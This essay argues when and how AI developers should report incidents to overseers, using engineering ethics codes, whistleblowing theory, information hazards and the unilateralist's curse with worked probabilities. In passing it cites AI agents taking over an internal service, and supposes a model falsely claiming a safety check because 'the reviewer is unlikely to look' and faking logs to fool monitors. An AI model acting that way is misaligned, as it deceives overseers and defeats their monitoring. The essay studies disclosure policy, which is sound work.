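The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), quoted in NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgment and this endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". The code also requires engineers to keep clients' information confidential, except where the law or the code itself authorises disclosure. Safety therefore outweighs confidentiality when engineers report to an authority, but the code does not tell them to go to the press.

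Notifying an authority once may not be enough. In one case, NSPE's ethics board approved of an engineer who had told a town supervisor about a danger, but added that he must go to county or state building officials if the town did not act within a set period, and that he should also write to the building's new owner. In another NSPE case, a county official never returned an engineer's call about a building that might collapse. OpenAI's email to an inbox for public tips raised the same problem, because a developer has not done its duty until a responsible official has the information.

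The board also limits the duty. NSPE's *Code Enforcement* cites the case of an engineer at a defence company who reported subcontractors' excessive costs and delays, and whose employer rejected the reports. Because public safety was not at stake, the board found that he had a right to take the matter further but no obligation to do so. Likewise, an engineer would have a right but no obligation to report an AI agent that buys eggs when its user only wanted the price. Few people who train AI models are likely to be licensed engineers, so the code rarely binds them, but its reasoning applies to their work.

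*DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006) quotes the philosopher Richard De George's stricter conditions for employees who want to go public about an unsafe product. Going public is permissible if the product will do serious harm, the employee has told her superiors, and she has then tried every internal channel, including the board of directors. It becomes obligatory only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

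De George had good reason to set strict conditions before calling whistleblowing a duty, since whistleblowers risk demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). But a developer that confidentially notifies its overseer risks much less, and it has no employer to whom it owes loyalty. De George's conditions would also have worked badly in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI engineer who saw the warning signs in May could hardly have proved that an attack was coming. Even after the agents took over an internal service in July, she would have had only six days to raise her concern through management to the board. For confidential notice to an overseer, it should be enough that the company reasonably believes serious harm is possible.

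These conditions treat disclosure as a way to prevent harm. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* contrasts that view with one defended by the philosopher Michael Davis, who focuses on guilt. His approach suits a developer whose own model did the damage, because that developer is more than a bystander and owes the victim an explanation even when it is too late to prevent the harm.

### When the details are dangerous

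The best argument for withholding information is that the truth can help someone do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways this can happen. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. So can a general idea without any details, because a capable group may need only to learn that something is possible. Drawing attention to a known weakness can also increase the risk, since an attacker would otherwise have to search through many possible targets. An incident report could therefore be hazardous even after the developer has removed every technical detail.

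A developer can reduce this danger by disclosing in stages. It tells the overseer at once, gives those who can repair the weakness the details they need, and gives the public an outline first and more after the repair. This works well when the danger lies in the details, but less well when the outline itself is dangerous. Each official who reads the full version is also another possible source of a leak.

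Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, so outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

Developers can often separate the dangerous details in an incident report from the merely embarrassing ones. The exact flaw that OpenAI's agents used could have helped an attacker, but the fact that staff let the test continue after an alert could not. A developer that cites safety as its reason for withholding both is withholding the second to protect its reputation.

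### Weak evidence and public alarm

Early evidence is often wrong. A developer that reports a suspicion may harm its own or its testing contractor's reputation over what turns out to be a software fault. It can limit this risk by telling the overseer how confident it is, which innocent explanations remain and when it expects to know more. But an official under pressure may repeat the suspicion as fact and leave out the caveats, and the developer cannot fully prevent that. Bostrom notes that when partial information is dangerous, the best response may be to provide more information. Here, that means updating the overseer promptly.

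The risk of panic is a reason to be careful about how and when the public is told. If people heard that an AI model could defeat the encryption protecting their bank accounts, some might rush to withdraw their money before anyone knew whether the accounts were at risk. This is not a reason to withhold the news from an overseer, which can prepare advice before the public is told. Wording also matters, since a vivid account can provoke a reaction that a dry one would not. But if people must act immediately to protect themselves, by changing a password or shutting down a machine, the developer or the overseer should tell them, even if some of them panic.

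### Trade secrets and self-incrimination

A detailed report could show a competitor how a developer trains its models. Filing it confidentially mostly solves this problem. *Secrecy and Access*, a law review article on environmental, health and safety information, warns against judging each claim of secrecy separately, because decision-makers may miss the cumulative effect. It argues that other businesses lose out when one firm's short-term interests delay or weaken the assessment of a risk. In AI, leaving out one paragraph about training methods might seem harmless. But if three developers each did this, nobody could see that the same method had produced the same misbehaviour at all three.

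Developers cannot count on absolute confidentiality. Techdirt's commentary *(Corporate) Information Wants To Be Free* argues that trade secret law does not prevent the US government from giving citizens urgent safety information, although it accepts that there are limits. A developer might therefore lose a valuable secret by reporting truthfully. That would be a real loss, but it would fall on a company that chose to run the risk, which the people in danger usually did not.

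A truthful report can also become evidence against the company or its staff. The moral objection to forced confession is strongest for individuals. An engineer who might go to prison has a serious objection to being forced to incriminate herself. American law seems right to give the privilege against self-incrimination to people and not to corporations. A company can usually describe what its model did without naming the employee who approved the test, and lawmakers can bar prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it.

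These protections are incomplete. In a team of four, an account of the decision may identify the person who made it, and one government's promise does not bind another country's prosecutors. An engineer in that position may reasonably decline to answer. But a right to remain silent does not permit false answers, and the company still has to report the event.

### An overseer that the developer does not trust

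Some overseers will lack the skill to understand a report. The developer can write it in plain language, offer a briefing and, if nothing happens, go to another authority, much as the engineers' ethics board advises. If no authority has the necessary expertise, a report may achieve little at first, but officials will not learn to understand reports unless they receive them.

An overseer that leaks is harder to deal with, because a leak can cause the harm that secrecy was meant to prevent. The developer could show officials the sensitive material on its own premises and let them take away only a summary, but this doesn't help if the summary is dangerous too. A developer that knows intruders are inside the overseer's network would be right to wait for a safe channel, but it should tell the overseer by telephone that it is waiting.

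The hardest objection is that the overseer may abuse what it learns. Officials could use reports to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to obtain a dangerous capability for themselves. Confidential reporting adds to the danger because the state then knows things that its citizens do not. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) cites the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who saw this as a conflict within democracy itself, since holding a government to account requires publicity. Giving a second body access to the reports, such as a court or a legislative committee, would make abuse harder, but would offer little protection where the government controls that body too.

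Defenders of state secrecy sometimes rely on threshold deontology, the view that a moral duty holds until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough. The Blog of the APA (2026), published by the American Philosophical Association, questions whether this justifies governments in keeping secrets from citizens. A developer could likewise argue that its duty to report to a government ends when that government becomes too dangerous. This is surely correct in an extreme case, since nobody would owe a full report to a regime that planned to use it against civilians. But the developer would set the threshold itself and would benefit from setting it low.

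A developer that reaches this point should refuse openly where it can, tell another legitimate authority and keep a dated record of its reasons. The overseer can challenge an open refusal in court, but if the developer lies, the overseer does not know there is anything to challenge. Lying is defensible only if refusing openly would itself cause the disaster, and no publicly known incident from 2026 came close to that.

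### The unilateralist's curse

A developer with a dangerous discovery may think that caution favours silence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the best-known argument for this. It describes a group whose members can each take some step alone, such as publishing the discovery. Each member estimates the step's net benefit, with some error. The most optimistic member is the one who acts, so the group takes harmful steps too often, even though all its members want the common good and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

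Suppose the step is harmful and each member has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of N members takes the step is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

In one of their examples, the step has a true value of −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four members and about 58% with five.

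The reverse problem arises when a step needs everyone's cooperation. The most pessimistic member can then block it, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

If five developers have each discovered a dangerous method, it becomes public as soon as one of them decides that publication is safe. Each should therefore be more reluctant to publish than its own estimate of the net benefit suggests. In one model of this problem, someone deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but a member of a group of four should act only if the estimate exceeds 1.

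Concealment from an overseer is closer to a veto. An overseer that wants to know whether several companies' models share a fault needs a report from each of them, so one silent company can prevent it from finding out. That company may be silent only because it has the most pessimistic view of officials or the most favourable view of its own model. Before withholding anything, its leaders should consider how likely they are to be the outlier.

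Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group share their evidence, adjust for the chance that they are the outlier, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. They sum up the last option as "comply in action, defy in thought". Sharing evidence is difficult when the dispute is about whether to share it. A confidential report partly solves this problem, because an outsider can weigh the evidence without it becoming public.

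An obvious objection is that some people have done great good by acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle of conformity, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, bases its reply on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful rebels more easily than harmful ones, and that a fair vote might include outsiders as well as people with access. They also accept that conformity does harm where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone.

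Silence is probably already common at AI companies, because publicity can harm the company and employees fear for their jobs. Asking staff to defer to their colleagues would make it even more common. An employee who reports alone and in confidence to an overseer also does little of the damage expected from the unilateralist's curse, since the overseer can still decide to do nothing.

### Five judges instead of one

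The value of a second opinion is easy to calculate. Suppose five independent judges examine a warning sign. Each has a 0.2 probability of missing a real danger and a 0.1 probability of raising a false alarm when there is no danger.

One judge misses 20% of real dangers. If any of five judges can raise the alarm, the chance of missing a real danger falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, but the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

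| Who must see a danger before the company reports it | Real dangers missed | False alarms when there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| One judge deciding alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 0.03% | 41% |
| Any two of five | 0.7% | 8% |
| Any three of five | 6% | 0.9% |
| All five | 67% | 0.001% |

Requiring any two of the five to agree is better in both respects than relying on one judge. Requiring all five to agree is a very poor way to catch real dangers. A company comes close to that rule if an engineer, her manager, a lawyer, the communications chief and the chief executive must all approve a report before it goes out.

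The best rule depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. One or two worried judges should be enough to send a confidential notice, but requiring a majority makes more sense for a public warning.

These figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently, but real reviewers often share a source of error. Five employees of one developer may read the same logs, trust the same monitoring software and hope for the same release date. If a model has faked the logs, it may fool all five.

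Suppose that the five judges share one opinion half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance that all of them miss a real danger then rises from 0.03% to about 10%. Two fully independent judges would do better, with a 4% chance that both miss it. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that voting reduces a group's bias only if its members' biases are at least partly independent.

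An overseer can improve the decision even if its staff are no cleverer than the developer's, provided they make different mistakes. They need the underlying records, because if they see only the developer's summary, they will inherit any errors in it.

### An ambiguous sign of deception

A developer might test an unreleased model 2,000 times and find that three of the outputs include a false claim to have run a safety check. Two of these look like confusion. In the third, the model's written reasoning includes a remark that the reviewer is unlikely to look. Nobody has been hurt, and California's law would probably not require a report.

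The developer could send the overseer a short confidential notice with the three transcripts, the innocent explanations and a date for an update. There are reasonable arguments for waiting, but they apply mainly to a public announcement. Models often cheat on difficult tests, a model's written reasoning is an uncertain guide to why it acted, and a headline about a lying AI would overstate what is known. If the notice costs $5 million, as in the earlier examples, and there is a 2% chance that the deception is real, sending it is worthwhile for society if early warning of a real case would prevent more than $250 million of harm on average.

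A large developer may see signs of unexpected behaviour every week, and most could wait for a periodic summary. But the developer should tell the overseer at once about any sign that the model has interfered with its own monitoring, because every later reassurance would depend on the same monitoring. At least one person outside the company should help decide which signs are serious. If the developer has already released a model with the same training, customers who rely on its safety checks may need a warning before the investigation ends.

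The developer also must not rerun the test until it gets a clean result and then report only that result. Such a report would mislead the overseer even if every statement in it were true.

### A capability that disclosure could spread

The weaknesses in encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 are a harder case. Their decision to tell the US government first and withhold their methods passes Bok's test fairly easily, since most people who rely on encryption would not want the methods published before the weaknesses were repaired. But other laboratories learned from the announcement that a model can find such weaknesses.

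Complete silence would not have been safer for long. Two companies had found the weaknesses independently, so a third might do the same and tell nobody. If both had kept their discoveries from the government, officials could not have seen that the danger was spreading or started work on replacements. Either company could also have published alone, which is the situation Bostrom and colleagues warn about. Issuing a joint statement and consulting the government reduced the chance that the more optimistic company would decide for both.

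Telling a government can also be dangerous. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody, while assuming correctly that other scientists were running similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

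A government that learns of a weakness in encryption might use it for spying and delay the repair. A developer can guard against this by also telling the people who maintain the encryption, and by agreeing a date after which it will tell other governments whose citizens depend on the same methods. The repair is a natural point for everyone to publish more.

Some dangerous capabilities may have no remedy. If a model found an easy way to make a lethal pathogen and no vaccine or treatment existed, there might never be a safe time to publish the method. The developer would be justified in keeping the method from the public indefinitely, and in showing the overseer only as much of it as the overseer needed to confirm the danger. The developer would still have to tell the overseer that the capability exists, which models have it and how the company is controlling access. Someone independent of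 both the company and the overseer should regularly review whether the secrecy is still necessary, because otherwise only the people keeping the secret could judge that.
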